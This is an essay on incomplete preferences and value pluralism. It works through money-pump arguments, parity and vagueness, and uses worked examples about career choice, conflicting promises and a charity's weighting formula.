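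One could therefore save completeness by giving up transitivity, but that does little to help anyone who wants a single ordering. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice, and arguably would do so only if the underlying ranking were complete. A complete ranking with Nina's pattern has to violate transitivity, but one with a gap does not.

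### Four explanations

Raz thinks the careers really are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In his view, Nina's reasons make both eligible, and her will settles which one she takes. The economist Amartya Sen's distinction between optimizing and maximizing helps show why her choice need not be irrational. Optimizing means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, which Nina cannot do. She can still maximize, which in Sen's sense means choosing something that is not worse than any alternative, because either job qualifies.

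Sen's rule may be too permissive. Suppose Nina could also become the orchestra's lawyer, a job she would rank second both for the quality of the legal work and for closeness to music. No job is better than this one overall, so Sen's rule allows it. Isaac Levi would not, because he requires an option to be best by at least one relevant consideration. That seems too strict if the job is only slightly worse than the firm for law and the orchestra for music. Donald Regan has a more basic objection to Raz. He thinks that if Nina has no more reason to take one job than the other, her decision happens to her and is not something she does, and she cannot make sense of it herself.

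Gaps in a ranking can arise even when there is nothing mysterious about the values involved. In Tenenbaum's *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (2024), someone plans dinner and a film, then finds that the only acceptable films run from six to ten, the same hours when the restaurants serve dinner, so one plan must be dropped. A slightly better print of a film is a reason to choose that film over another, but it does not settle whether to skip dinner. Tenenbaum thinks such choices are very common and that it is usually permissible to go either way. He argues that most theories of incomparable options fail to explain why a choice between careers can still be agonizing.

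Ruth Chang denies that Nina's careers are incomparable. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), she calls two options incomparable only when no positive relation of value holds between them, and she argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only such relations. Her argument, applied to Nina, starts by cutting the firm's salary until law is clearly the worse career, say at $20,000, which makes the two careers comparable. The salary then rises in steps of $1,000. Chang argues that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different options incomparable if they were comparable before. The careers must therefore still be comparable at $90,000, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang says that they are "on a par".

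Critics have questioned this reasoning, which resembles the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Each step seems harmless, but it does not follow that seventy of them together are harmless. If Chang is right, Nina can base her choice on a comparison, though it does not favor either job. Wlodek Rabinowicz counts two options as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one, so two people who know the same facts could reasonably choose differently. Chang adds that Nina can give herself a reason by committing to one of the careers.

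John Broome thinks the difficulty comes from the vagueness of "better". He compares the orchestra job with a series of law jobs, each with a higher salary than the last. The orchestra job is better than the law jobs at the low end and worse than those at the high end. For the law jobs in between, neither "the orchestra job is better" nor "the law job is better" is true. Raz holds that both statements are false in these cases, while Broome holds that they are neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

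Broome relies on his collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose that at some salaries it were false that the firm was better and also false that the orchestra was better. As the salary fell, we would expect to reach a blurred border, where it was still false that the firm was better but no longer quite false that the orchestra was. By the collapsing principle, the orchestra would then simply be better, so the border could not be blurred. Since "better" does have blurred borders, Broome concludes that there are no salaries at which both statements are false. Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to the principle, and more recent defenders of his view argue instead that it is simpler. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains Nina's case, there is no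 need to add incomparability or parity. On this view, Nina cannot find out which career is better by doing more research, but neither job is definitely the wrong one. Broome also insists that the vague zone can be wide and that the choices within it can matter a great deal.

Regan holds that one option is always better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, and that Nina doesn't know which. On this view, she should keep investigating if she has time. Her ignorance explains why the raise doesn't convince her that law is the better career, since $1,000 is tiny compared with what she may be wrong about. But it does not fully explain her indecision. If she thought the firm was as likely to be better by some amount as to be worse by the same amount, the two jobs would have equal expected value, and an extra $1,000 would be enough to make the firm the better choice. To explain why she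 is still undecided, Regan would have to say that Nina's credences are unsettled too, or that she is making a mistake.

The explanations can lead to different choices when there is risk. Suppose an agency will toss a coin to place Nina in a job, and she can choose between two schemes. Under the generous scheme, heads sends her to the firm at $91,000 and tails to the orchestra at $51,000. Under the plain scheme, heads sends her to the orchestra at $50,000 and tails to the firm at $90,000. If she has a complete ranking that is vague or unknown to her, the generous scheme is better, because it has the higher expected utility on every ranking that values money. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, the answer is less obvious, because however the coin lands, the job she gets under the generous scheme is not better than the one she would get under the plain scheme.

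Caspar Hare, who introduced this problem in 2010, argued that one should take the extra money anyway, but several philosophers have argued the opposite. Francis and Gustafsson side with Hare in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* because the generous scheme offers results Nina prefers, with the same probabilities. Fallenstein's assumption that only outcomes and their probabilities matter leads to the same answer. Swapping heads and tails in the plain scheme doesn't change its probabilities, and the generous scheme then gives a better result whichever way the coin lands. A person who cannot rank some outcomes can therefore still have clear preferences between gambles over them.

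### Swapping jobs at a loss

Suppose Nina has taken the firm's job at $91,000. The orchestra then offers her a place at $50,000, and she accepts because she doesn't think it is worse. Later the firm offers to take her back at $90,000, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has her original job but earns $1,000 less. Chang described this money pump in 1997.

The puzzle has some good answers when the options are careers. Broome points out that people change their minds, and sees no puzzle if Nina has repudiated her earlier choice. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that someone who keeps switching misunderstands what makes a career worth having, because success in one depends on sticking with it. These answers do not help a dealer who swaps eggs for albums and back again.

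A more general answer is that nothing forces Nina to lose. An agent with cyclic preferences wants each trade that leads to its loss, but Nina could refuse either offer without acting against any preference. If she stayed with the orchestra, no one would profit from her.

Gustafsson nevertheless tries to show that her gap is irrational. He starts from the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. If Nina foresaw both offers and accepted both, her sequence of choices was irrational. At least one of those choices must have been irrational, unless the fault lies in her preferences or beliefs. Gustafsson argues that it cannot be the second, because by then the job at $91,000 is gone and she prefers neither of the two remaining jobs to the other, so it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the person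 will actually do later, so it was irrational for Nina to leave the firm even if she would have stayed with the orchestra.

If Nina is cautious and accepts this reasoning, she is safe from the simple pump, but her caution exposes her to a longer one. Suppose she has the firm's job at $91,000 and knows that she will get four offers in this order. The offers stop once she accepts one, and she keeps her current job if she refuses them all.

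1. The firm at $90,000.
2. The firm at $89,000.
3. The orchestra at $50,000.
4. The orchestra at $49,000.

The argument assumes that none of these small differences in pay makes Nina prefer one career to the other. Gustafsson works backward from the last offer, where Nina could either keep her job or take the orchestra at $49,000. If she refuses the third offer, the orchestra at $50,000, she may end up in the orchestra at $49,000, which is worse, and she cannot get anything she prefers to what she refused. So if she is cautious, she accepts the third offer. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the firm at $89,000 and the orchestra at $50,000, and she could choose either. If she refuses the first offer, the firm at $90,000, she may therefore end up with the firm at $89,000, and again she cannot get anything she prefers to what she refused. She accepts the first offer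 and earns $1,000 a year less than if she had refused every offer.

No employer is likely to make Nina this series of offers, but Gustafsson argues that her rationality should not depend on luck. In his view, preferences that would force an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises. He also argues that completeness is less demanding than it sounds, because Nina would not need to rank every pair of options in advance. She would only need a procedure that produced a ranking whenever she compared two of them, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum.

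### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley answers the money pump with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. If Nina gives up the firm at $91,000 for the orchestra, she will then refuse the firm at $90,000. She does not prefer the firm at $90,000 to the orchestra, so by her own standards she loses nothing by refusing it.

The policy also protects her from the longer pump. If she has refused the orchestra at $50,000, she will not take it at $49,000, so refusing the third offer leaves her with the firm at $91,000. If she has refused the firm at $90,000, she will not take it at $89,000. Refusing the first offer can therefore end only with the firm at $91,000 or the orchestra at $50,000. Neither is worse than the firm at $90,000, so she no longer has any reason to accept a pay cut as a precaution.

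Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if its preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could force it to act against a preference by ruling out Y for being worse than X and leaving only Z, which is worse than Y. But by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw these options would have kept X.

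Without the foresight that the proof assumes, the policy can forbid every available option. Suppose Nina leaves the firm for the orchestra without knowing that the orchestra is about to cut her pay to $25,000, which she would like less than the firm at $90,000. If the firm then offers to take her back at $90,000, both of her options are worse than the $91,000 job she gave up, so the policy forbids both. Yet she should obviously go back to the firm. Thornley thinks such losses come from a lack of knowledge and need not indicate a defect in her preferences.

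Gustafsson would object that the policy takes account of a sunk cost. He thinks that once the job at $91,000 is gone, only the remaining options should matter. But people usually warn against considering sunk costs because it leads someone to choose what they now like less, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Nina likes neither remaining option less than the other, so she can use the lost job to decide between them without choosing something she likes less. Gustafsson acknowledges that if it were irrational to break such a tie-breaking rule, one of his argument's assumptions would be false and the argument would fail.

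Gustafsson and Thornley are also asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and an agent that could permissibly break its policy might still permissibly lose money. Thornley asks whether capable artificial agents will have complete preferences. To answer that, it is enough that they have good reason to adopt the policy and can keep to it. His answer is convincing for agents of that kind. Whether it is convincing for people depends on whether a sensible plan can still give them a reason to follow it after they have made it.

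A policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down does not prevent every kind of waste. Suppose Nina has the firm's job at $90,000 and knows that if she moves to the orchestra, the firm will offer her $91,000 to return. If she stays, she follows the policy, since nobody has yet offered her the job at $91,000, but she misses a sure gain. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences cannot force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen proposes a rule for choosing between whole plans. At each point, the agent picks a currently acceptable plan that was not worse than another plan available earlier. Nina would reject staying put, because she prefers the plan that leads back to the firm at $91,000.

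Other decision theorists have argued for gaps without relying on money pumps. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality requires neither completeness nor full transitivity, and that a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura is enough. This condition forbids any chain in which each option is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first. Like Jeffrey's compromise, it allows any gaps that the agent could fill without contradiction.

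### A committee that must agree

A committee that acts only when every member agrees can stand in for the donor whose weight is unsettled. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, showed in 2019 that this equivalence holds for any preferences over a finite set of options, provided that the preferences contain no cycles. Nina's committee needs only two members. One ranks the firm at $91,000 first, the firm at $90,000 second and the orchestra last. The other ranks the orchestra first, then the firm's offers in the same order. Both prefer the higher salary, but they disagree about every comparison with the orchestra. Some sets of preferences need more members. The number needed equals the number of dimensions required to plot the options so that one option is better than another exactly when it is further along every axis.

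Wentworth took a missing preference to mean that the committee keeps what it has. It refuses to trade the firm at $91,000 for the orchestra, or the orchestra for the firm, so it never starts on the simple money pump. He gave the example of traders who each maximize a utility function and can together form a market that nobody can exploit. The market as a whole has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth came to be distributed among the traders. He suggested that people might also behave more like a committee than like a single maximizer.

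But the committee misses a sure gain that an agent following Petersen's rule would get. If it has the firm at $90,000, the member who favors law vetoes the move to the orchestra, so the committee never gets the offer of $91,000. The difference between avoiding sure losses and collecting sure gains was central to a conversation that Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had with Wentworth and retold in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares changed Wentworth's mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them.

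In their example, John and David must share a pizza. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. A few times, someone offers to swap their pizza for one of a random kind, and either of them can veto the swap. John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni. They may therefore be stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

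Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto over one of these exchanges. As a pair they would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, a complete ordering of the three. This could be a bad deal for David if anchovy often became pepperoni and mushroom rarely became anchovy. So they let chance decide whether each veto lapses, and set the probabilities so that they expect anchovy exactly as often as before. On net, pepperoni sometimes replaces mushroom. If that happens 10 percent of the time, each gains 0.1 in expected utility.

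John and David together rank pepperoni above mushroom, but they rank anchovy neither above nor below either of them. The two law salaries and the orchestra fit the same pattern. Wentworth and Lorell argue that wherever this pattern occurs, some contract of this kind offers an improvement, and that preferences without the pattern already fit a utility function. They describe their argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. Oddly, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They must also agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that both find attractive.

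Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, a shortsighted veto. He agrees that this rule wastes opportunities but says an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a better one. His reply works better for a person than for a group. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so once they have the anchovy pizza he has a reason to break any informal understanding, and John needs a contract that binds David. Nina has no preference between the orchestra and the firm, so she can take one job on the way to a better version of the other, and no one has to give way. She needs a plan if she is a single person whose weights are unsettled, but something like a contract if she really consists of two parties with definite wants.

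### Does the policy fill the gap?

Someone might object that Thornley's policy amounts to a complete ordering. After Nina leaves the firm at $91,000 for the orchestra, she refuses the firm at $90,000, just as she would if she preferred the orchestra. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* made a similar objection to Petersen's rule, arguing that the agent fills the gaps in its preferences at the very start, when it settles on a plan.

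We can check this with the small-improvement test. Suppose the firm now offers Nina $92,000. This is no worse than any offer she has turned down, so her policy lets her go back to the firm or stay with the orchestra. If she had come to rank the orchestra above the firm at $91,000 as part of a complete ordering, she would also have a definite ranking of the two at $92,000, even if it was a tie. Her policy settles how she will respond to the lower offers but leaves the higher ones open, so the gap in her ranking is smaller but remains.

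The range of offers that Nina could either accept or refuse may keep shrinking. If she refuses $92,000 and later $120,000, she will never accept less than $120,000 to return to the firm, as long as she keeps to the policy. If she then accepts $125,000, her choices look like those of someone who always had a price between $120,000 and $125,000. Whenever she knows the whole series of offers in advance and picks a plan that is not worse than any other, some complete ordering would have led to the same choices, because we can rank that plan first without contradicting any preference she already has. An observer who saw only her career could not tell whether she had started with that ordering.

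But another person with the same preferences as Nina could have stayed at the firm when the orchestra first offered $50,000. That person would later refuse the orchestra at $49,000, and their career would fit an ordering that favors law. Their shared preferences did not favor either ordering. Nina can therefore avoid every loss that Gustafsson describes and end up acting as if she had a direction, although she had none when she began.

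## Can someone choose well between values that share no common scale?

Nina can follow a plan that protects her from losing money and still take the wrong job. That may not matter much for careers, where few people think there is one right answer, but it is more troubling when other people have claims on the person choosing.

Leila has promised to meet her friend Sam for lunch. On her way she finds a stranger who has fallen off his bicycle and is lying badly hurt in the road, with nobody else to help. She should obviously stop. It is not obvious what she should do if she has instead promised to stand beside Sam at his mother's funeral, and the cyclist has a broken wrist and faces an hour alone and in pain before an ambulance comes. She has no common unit for measuring her promise against the cyclist's pain, but value pluralists think she can still choose well.

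### Several duties and a considered opinion

The lunch case is adapted from *The Right and the Good* (1930), in which the British philosopher W. D. Ross argued against G. E. Moore's view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. On Moore's view, Leila should stop because helping the cyclist does more good than lunch. Ross agreed that she should stop but rejected this explanation. People usually keep a promise because they made it, without thinking about the total consequences. Suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise, but Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify doing so.

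Ross concluded that there are several basic kinds of duty: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to see that happiness goes to those who merit it, to do good to others, to improve oneself and to avoid injuring anyone. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each would be a person's actual duty if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. When they conflict, a person must study the situation until they form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one is more pressing. Ross thought the general duties were as certain as the axioms of arithmetic, but he claimed no certainty about particular cases. He compared deciding such cases to judging the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from a list of the poem's merits and defects.

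The example of the 1,001 units does not rule out a common scale. If Leila counted a broken promise as a loss of 200 units, she would keep her promise at 1,001 and break it only for more than 1,200. But Ross thought that a promise binds more or less strictly according to the circumstances, and that no principle lets us derive a verdict from the general duties. He answered the complaint that this leaves people without guidance by saying that Moore's view has the same problem, since someone who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also has only an opinion about which is the greater good.

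### Conflicts that judgement may or may not settle

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, thought that when goods such as liberty and equality, his best-known example, conflict, people lose something of real worth whichever they choose. Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, finds four claims in Berlin's work: goods differ in kind, they can conflict, they are sometimes incommensurable, and they are in some sense objective. According to Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, the early Berlin thought that reason cannot resolve these conflicts, and that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they can only end the conflicts by choosing.

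This view is too pessimistic about Leila's lunch, which has a clear answer even though it sets loyalty to a friend against help for a stranger, just as the funeral does. Blum similarly argues that legislatures weigh liberty against equality all the time, and that their debates would be pointless if reason had no bearing on the result. Berlin himself later partly abandoned the position. He also wrote that deciding rationally in such cases means deciding in the light of general ideals and a society's overall pattern of life. Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, objects that this appeals only to the standards people happen to have, which may be bad ones.

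Thomas Nagel gave judgement a larger role in *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977). He begins by observing that reasons come from many sources, but a person can make only one decision. He separates the resulting conflicts from decisions that are merely difficult, such as a patient's choice between chemotherapy and surgery without knowing which will work better. Leila might know exactly what will happen to Sam and to the cyclist and still be unable to bring the two together in a single judgement. She could not even call them evenly balanced, because that too requires comparable quantities. In the worst cases, each option has decisive support, so whichever she chooses, she acts against reasons she cannot claim are outweighed.

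One way to choose is to follow a fixed order of precedence. Kant, as Ross describes him, did not allow anyone to break a promise in order to relieve distress, so Leila would have to go to lunch while the cyclist bled. Nagel thought no such order was likely to be correct, because a large amount of a lower value will outweigh a small amount of a higher one. He also rejected any general system of priorities. He relied instead on what Aristotle called practical wisdom, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006). Someone who has justified a choice as far as possible may proceed "without further justification, but without irrationality either".

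### Regret after the right choice

Suppose Leila rightly stays with the cyclist and misses the funeral. Bernard Williams thought she could still reasonably regret missing it. In *Ethical consistency* (1965), he compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If Leila finds that two of her beliefs contradict each other, she has reason to give one up, and then nothing of it remains. But a desire she does not act on can survive as regret for what she missed. Williams thought moral claims were more like desires. Ross had noticed the same thing, and held that a person who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, though not shame, and must make it up to the other person somehow.

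Williams's view creates a problem for the logic of "ought". If Leila ought to be with Sam and ought to help the cyclist, it seems to follow that she ought to do both. But she cannot do both, and many philosophers hold that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Williams therefore rejected the inference from two separate obligations to a combined one. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that moral conflicts are possible but thinks rejecting every use of the inference is too crude.

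Williams and Michael Stocker took regret as evidence that values differ in kind. Someone who takes ten dollars instead of five has no reason to regret it, because the ten dollars include everything the five would have provided. If Leila's options differed only in how much of one value they contained, she would likewise have no reason to regret choosing the one with more.

Thomas Hurka, himself a pluralist, has given monists a good answer. Someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another can regret that the second person got none. In the same way, Leila can regret that Sam stood alone, even if comfort for Sam and relief for the cyclist are the same value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is not moral regret, because a monist about pleasure cares morally about pleasure, and "pleasure for Sam" is not a further value. Blum adds that Leila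 could regret being in such a situation without having reason to regret her choice.

These replies do not quite defeat Hurka's answer. A monist can believe that only well-being matters and still see that the cyclist's relief does nothing for Sam, so Leila's regret may show only that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. In a fairer test, only one person could gain or lose. Suppose the injured cyclist is Sam, who once made Leila promise never to call an ambulance for him, and she calls one and saves his life. If she still owes him an apology, and would owe it even if he were not upset, then keeping her promise to Sam matters apart from his welfare. A monist could say that the apology repairs a trust that is good for both of them, but many people would think this leaves something out.

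Fives (2024) argues that Williams's own account also needs a further step to explain why one should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Ross's duty to make amends might supply that step, since the promise would then still require something of Leila. In any case, regret cannot show that she lacks a single ordering, since even the donor with fixed weights could feel it.

### Does consistent judgement already contain a scale?

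A monist might present Leila with a series of injuries, each slightly worse than the last, and ask when she would leave the funeral. Her answer shows how she trades off that promise against that kind of suffering. If her answers to enough such questions, including some about risks, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, she has a utility function, even if she has never thought of one.

The pluralist can accept this and deny that the numbers explain Leila's judgements. On this view, the judgements come first and the scale records them. Williams called the assumption that two considerations can be weighed against each other only through a common one "at once very powerful and utterly baseless" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). James Griffin likewise argued that people can rank different goods by their worth to a life without supposing that all the goods contain a further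 "super-value".

Tucker doubts that a scale of this kind measures anything. One can add a person's temperature to their IQ, but the total measures neither heat nor intelligence. This is a fair objection to anyone who says that the total is an amount of goodness, but not to a utility function, which does not measure goodness. She may also have no definite switching point. If she has no ranking for a range of injuries in the middle, her judgements can be consistent but incomplete, as Nina's were.

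Pluralists still have to explain what Leila is judging when she decides that one option is better. Ruth Chang answers that every comparison relies on a more comprehensive "covering value" that has the conflicting values as parts. In an example that Blum retells, a philosophy department chooses between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one with slightly more historical sensitivity. The first is better because she has more philosophical talent, which includes both originality and historical sensitivity. Chang thinks that loyalty and mercy have a covering value too, though it has no name. Blum points out that one can then ask why the department should hire for philosophical rather than musical talent. The answer seems to need a wider value, and accepting a single value that covered all the others would look much like monism. Chang's defenders would have to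 show that the component values are more basic than the covering value.

### Can anyone check the judge?

If Leila cannot state an exchange rate between the values, Sam may wonder whether she used good judgement or just did what she felt like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that practical wisdom can seem like "a kind of magical vision". A person who says that an hour of severe pain outweighs any promise to attend a ceremony has at least stated a rule that others can examine.

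Leila can also give them reasons to examine. Bourke treats the ability to explain one's choice as a mark of practical reasoning, and argues that people can do this using the details of the case when no common measure exists. Leila could explain that Sam had his sister beside him while the cyclist had nobody. Sam might answer that Leila knew he and his sister do not speak.

Others can also compare her decisions. Suppose she left the funeral to help someone with a broken wrist, and a week later rode past someone with a broken leg to avoid being late for lunch. If the cases were otherwise alike, at least one choice was wrong, because her promise to be at lunch mattered less than her promise to be at the funeral, and the broken leg was worse than the broken wrist. As with the trades on Monday and Tuesday, others can see the mistake without knowing the right exchange rate.

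But this method finds only inconsistencies. If Leila always favors her friends too much, her decisions will be consistent, and a stated rate would expose the bias more quickly. That matters more for a hospital administrator or a foundation, whose decisions affect many people who never hear the reasons, than between friends. A stated rate can still be wrong, though, and a monist need not recommend calculating with one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory can hold that one value determines which acts are right and still advise people to decide in some other way.

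### Good enough for each goal

In *Rationality within Reason*, David Schmidtz (1992) defends satisficing as a way to avoid some of these comparisons. Satisficing means setting a standard for what is good enough and stopping at the first option that meets it. Schmidtz imagines choosing between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. His friends tell him to maximize expected utility, but he has "nothing but question marks to plug into it". The philosopher Jay Rosenberg satisficed when he bought a house. He listed the features he wanted, resolved to take the first house that had 85 percent of them, and bought the first one he saw.

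Stopping early leaves time and energy for other goals, so satisficing within each part of life can make life as a whole go better. Someone with a complete ranking of possible lives could have good reason to do it. But satisficing does not justify choosing the worse of two known options. Michael Slote had argued that a person could rationally do so, but Schmidtz disagrees. Someone offered $200,000 and $210,000 for their house, who prefers the larger sum, cannot defend taking the smaller by saying that it is enough, since the larger is enough too.

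Leila could ask what would be good enough for each person. The cyclist needs an ambulance, a coat and some company, and Sam needs her at the graveside. She might then see that she can call for help, wait until a neighbor comes out, and reach the cemetery late but in time for the burial. She could easily miss this option if she asked only whose claim was stronger.

If no option is good enough for both, satisficing does not settle the choice. Schmidtz accepts that when several goals conflict and none is subordinate to another, there may be no best trade-off. A person can still reject options that advance none of the goals, including endless deliberation, and then simply pick from the rest. He thinks the resulting regrets are worth risking, because a life without such conflicts would have no room for both ideals and loved ones. But his theory is about making one's own life go well, and he sets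 moral obligation aside. Sam might reasonably want a better reason from Leila than that she had to pick something.

### How several dimensions combine

Nagel and Ross did not try to give general rules for combining values. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, look for rules that a pluralist can accept without first fixing exchange rates between values. They define a dimension as a distinct respect in which things can be good or bad and which affects their overall value. Their main principle is Strong Pareto: if one option is better on some dimension and at least as good on all the others, it is better overall. For instance, if a doctor is already with the cyclist and Leila could add nothing there, she should go to Sam.

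Chang has argued that even Strong Pareto can fail, because extra pleasure might unbalance a life and make it worse. Hedden and Muñoz compare a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning with one that scores 100 and 50. They reply that if imbalance makes the second life worse, then balance is a dimension too. They suggest scoring it as minus twice the gap between the other two scores, which gives 0 for the first life and −100 for the second. The second life is then worse in one respect, so Strong Pareto no longer implies that it is better. Like Fallenstein's rich descriptions of outcomes, this reply could protect the principle from almost any counterexample unless there are limits on what counts as a dimension. Hedden and Muñoz require each dimension to be a genuine way of being good or bad, and admit that this is a bit fuzzy.

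Under a slightly stronger principle, an option is better overall if it is better on one dimension and *not worse* on the others. This principle leads to trouble. Suppose three people will each become a professor or a journalist, and the two lives are incomparable for each of them. A slightly better version of the professor's life is also available.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
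| Person 1 | journalist | better professor | professor |
| Person 2 | professor | journalist | better professor |
| Person 3 | better professor | professor | journalist |

Plan A is better than B for Person 3, B is better than C for Person 1, and C is better than A for Person 2. In each comparison, the first plan is not worse for anyone. The principle therefore ranks the plans in a circle. This example, which Hedden and Muñoz adapt from Caspar Hare, shows that one cannot ignore the respects in which two options are incomparable and decide by the rest. If Leila cannot compare what two plans would do for Sam, a small advantage for the cyclist need not settle the choice.

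Hedden and Muñoz also propose, as a working hypothesis, that how two options compare overall depends only on how they compare on each relevant dimension. This seems to conflict with Ross's view that the importance of a promise varies with the circumstances. They would look for a deeper dimension that explains the variation. The promise to attend the funeral may matter more than the promise of lunch because Sam is relying on it more. If so, Leila should weigh reliance. A fixed rule with more dimensions could explain many apparent changes of weight in this way, but the hypothesis doesn't specify the weights or guarantee a complete ranking.

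### Where pluralism and a single ordering part ways

Tucker argues that the word "pluralism" covers two views. Weak pluralism holds that several properties, such as pleasure and knowledge, make things good, but that there is only one kind of goodness. A weak pluralist can still maximize a single score, as the donor with the function x + 5y does. Strong pluralism holds that there are several kinds of goodness, which no common scale can measure. Tucker thinks this makes it impossible to maximize the good and leaves it unclear how anyone could choose rationally when the kinds conflict.

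That conclusion depends on his assumption that values without a common scale cannot be compared at all, which Chang and Williams deny. The strict view that Ross attributes to Kant shows that an ordering does not need an exchange rate between values. A person could rank outcomes first by how well she keeps her promises, and use the relief of suffering only to break ties. This would be a complete ordering, though it violates Continuity and gives a terrible answer when the cyclist is dying. Strong pluralism conflicts with a single ordering only if it leaves some pair of options unranked, as Berlin and Nagel thought it sometimes would.

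Ross's pluralism also conflicts with Fallenstein's idea of a direction even when an agent's ranking of outcomes has no gaps. Ross thought Moore's theory neglected "the highly personal character of duty". Suppose Leila and a neighbor, Omar, have each made a promise to a friend, and only one of the promises can be kept. If all else is equal, Ross's view gives each of them a special reason to keep their own promise. Each could have a complete ranking of outcomes, with Leila's favoring outcomes where she keeps her promises and Omar's favoring outcomes where he keeps his. They would then steer the world in different directions even though they agreed on every principle of ethics. This would be true even if keeping one's promises were the only duty.

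## Is it irresponsible to let a formula settle the trade-off?

Marta runs a small charity that pays for reading classes and a clinic. For next year she has to choose between the same two plans the donor faced earlier. Plan A would do more for reading, and plan B would do more for long lives. She finds a formula online that counts one long life as equal to five readers. Plan B gets the higher score, so she closes most of the classes. When a pupil asks why, Marta answers that the formula decided.

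But plan A would have scored higher at any weight below 4. Whoever set the weight at 5 largely decided the choice in favor of plan B, and Marta doesn't know who that was or why they chose 5.

Fallenstein was objecting to something like this in the 2012 exchange. The objection took only a few lines there, but it amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The laws of rationality do not fix the weights on a person's goals.
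2. The person has to act, and most actions advance some goals at the expense of others, so something will settle the trade-off.
3. If rationality does not settle it, either the person does or something else does, such as a habit or a stranger's formula.
4. Someone who lets something else settle a question that is theirs to answer, and then treats the result as what rationality requires, evades a responsibility.

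The conclusion is that people should choose their weights themselves.

The axioms of expected utility theory leave open both the weights and attitudes to risk. Suppose Marta thinks that, compared with losing both, keeping the clinic would be twice as great a gain as keeping the classes. She still has to decide whether she would give up guaranteed funding for the classes to get a 50% chance of saving the clinic. Fallenstein warned in an essay that nobody can state how much they value various outcomes and leave the rest to decision theory, because they must also decide what they are willing to risk.

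Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, agree. Their example is a cellist in an apartment building who must decide whether to practice late before a rehearsal. The theory does not determine how much a good rehearsal is worth or how likely the neighbors are to be angry. If her answers are inconsistent, she has to revise some of them, but the theory doesn't specify which. They add that there may be no objectively correct answers, and that she has to decide.

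The third premise is the weak point because it leaves out the possibility that Marta could discover the right weight. If there is a fact about how much a long life matters compared with learning to read, she should look for it rather than choose a weight, just as a juror should try to find out whether the defendant was at the scene. This was roughly Wei Dai's position, since he wanted to work out what his preferences should be and was willing to try several methods. Fallenstein could answer that Dai would still have to judge which method to trust. That is true, but a juror also has to judge which witness to trust, and this does not make the verdict a matter of choice.

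The conclusion also supports less than Fallenstein recommended. Even if Marta has to settle one trade-off between two plans, it doesn't follow that she must settle every trade-off she could ever face, as a single direction would require.

### Owning, answering and keeping one's word

"Responsibility" has at least three meanings here. It can mean owning a choice, that is, recognizing it as one's own doing and not blaming something else for it. It can mean being answerable to other people, who are owed reasons and may question and reject them. It can also mean having obligations, such as keeping the promises one has made.

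Marta could meet one of these standards and fail the others. If she told the pupil "I chose the number 5 and I would choose it again", she would own the decision, but the pupil would still have no reason to accept it. If she had promised a teacher two more years of work, she would owe him or her that work, or an apology and some compensation, even if her weights were perfect and she could explain each one.

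Fallenstein used "responsibility" to mean ownership, but Dai took it to mean obligation, and replied that he had to keep his promises to others and little else. He had never promised anyone to choose a direction for the world, so he could not see whom he would be letting down. Both could be right, since Dai may owe nobody a direction and still deceive himself if he treats the result of a bargaining formula as the only rational answer. But he had not proposed to do that, and his plan left the final judgment to him.

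Neither of them discussed answerability, although it matters most in Marta's case, where other people bear the cost of her choice.

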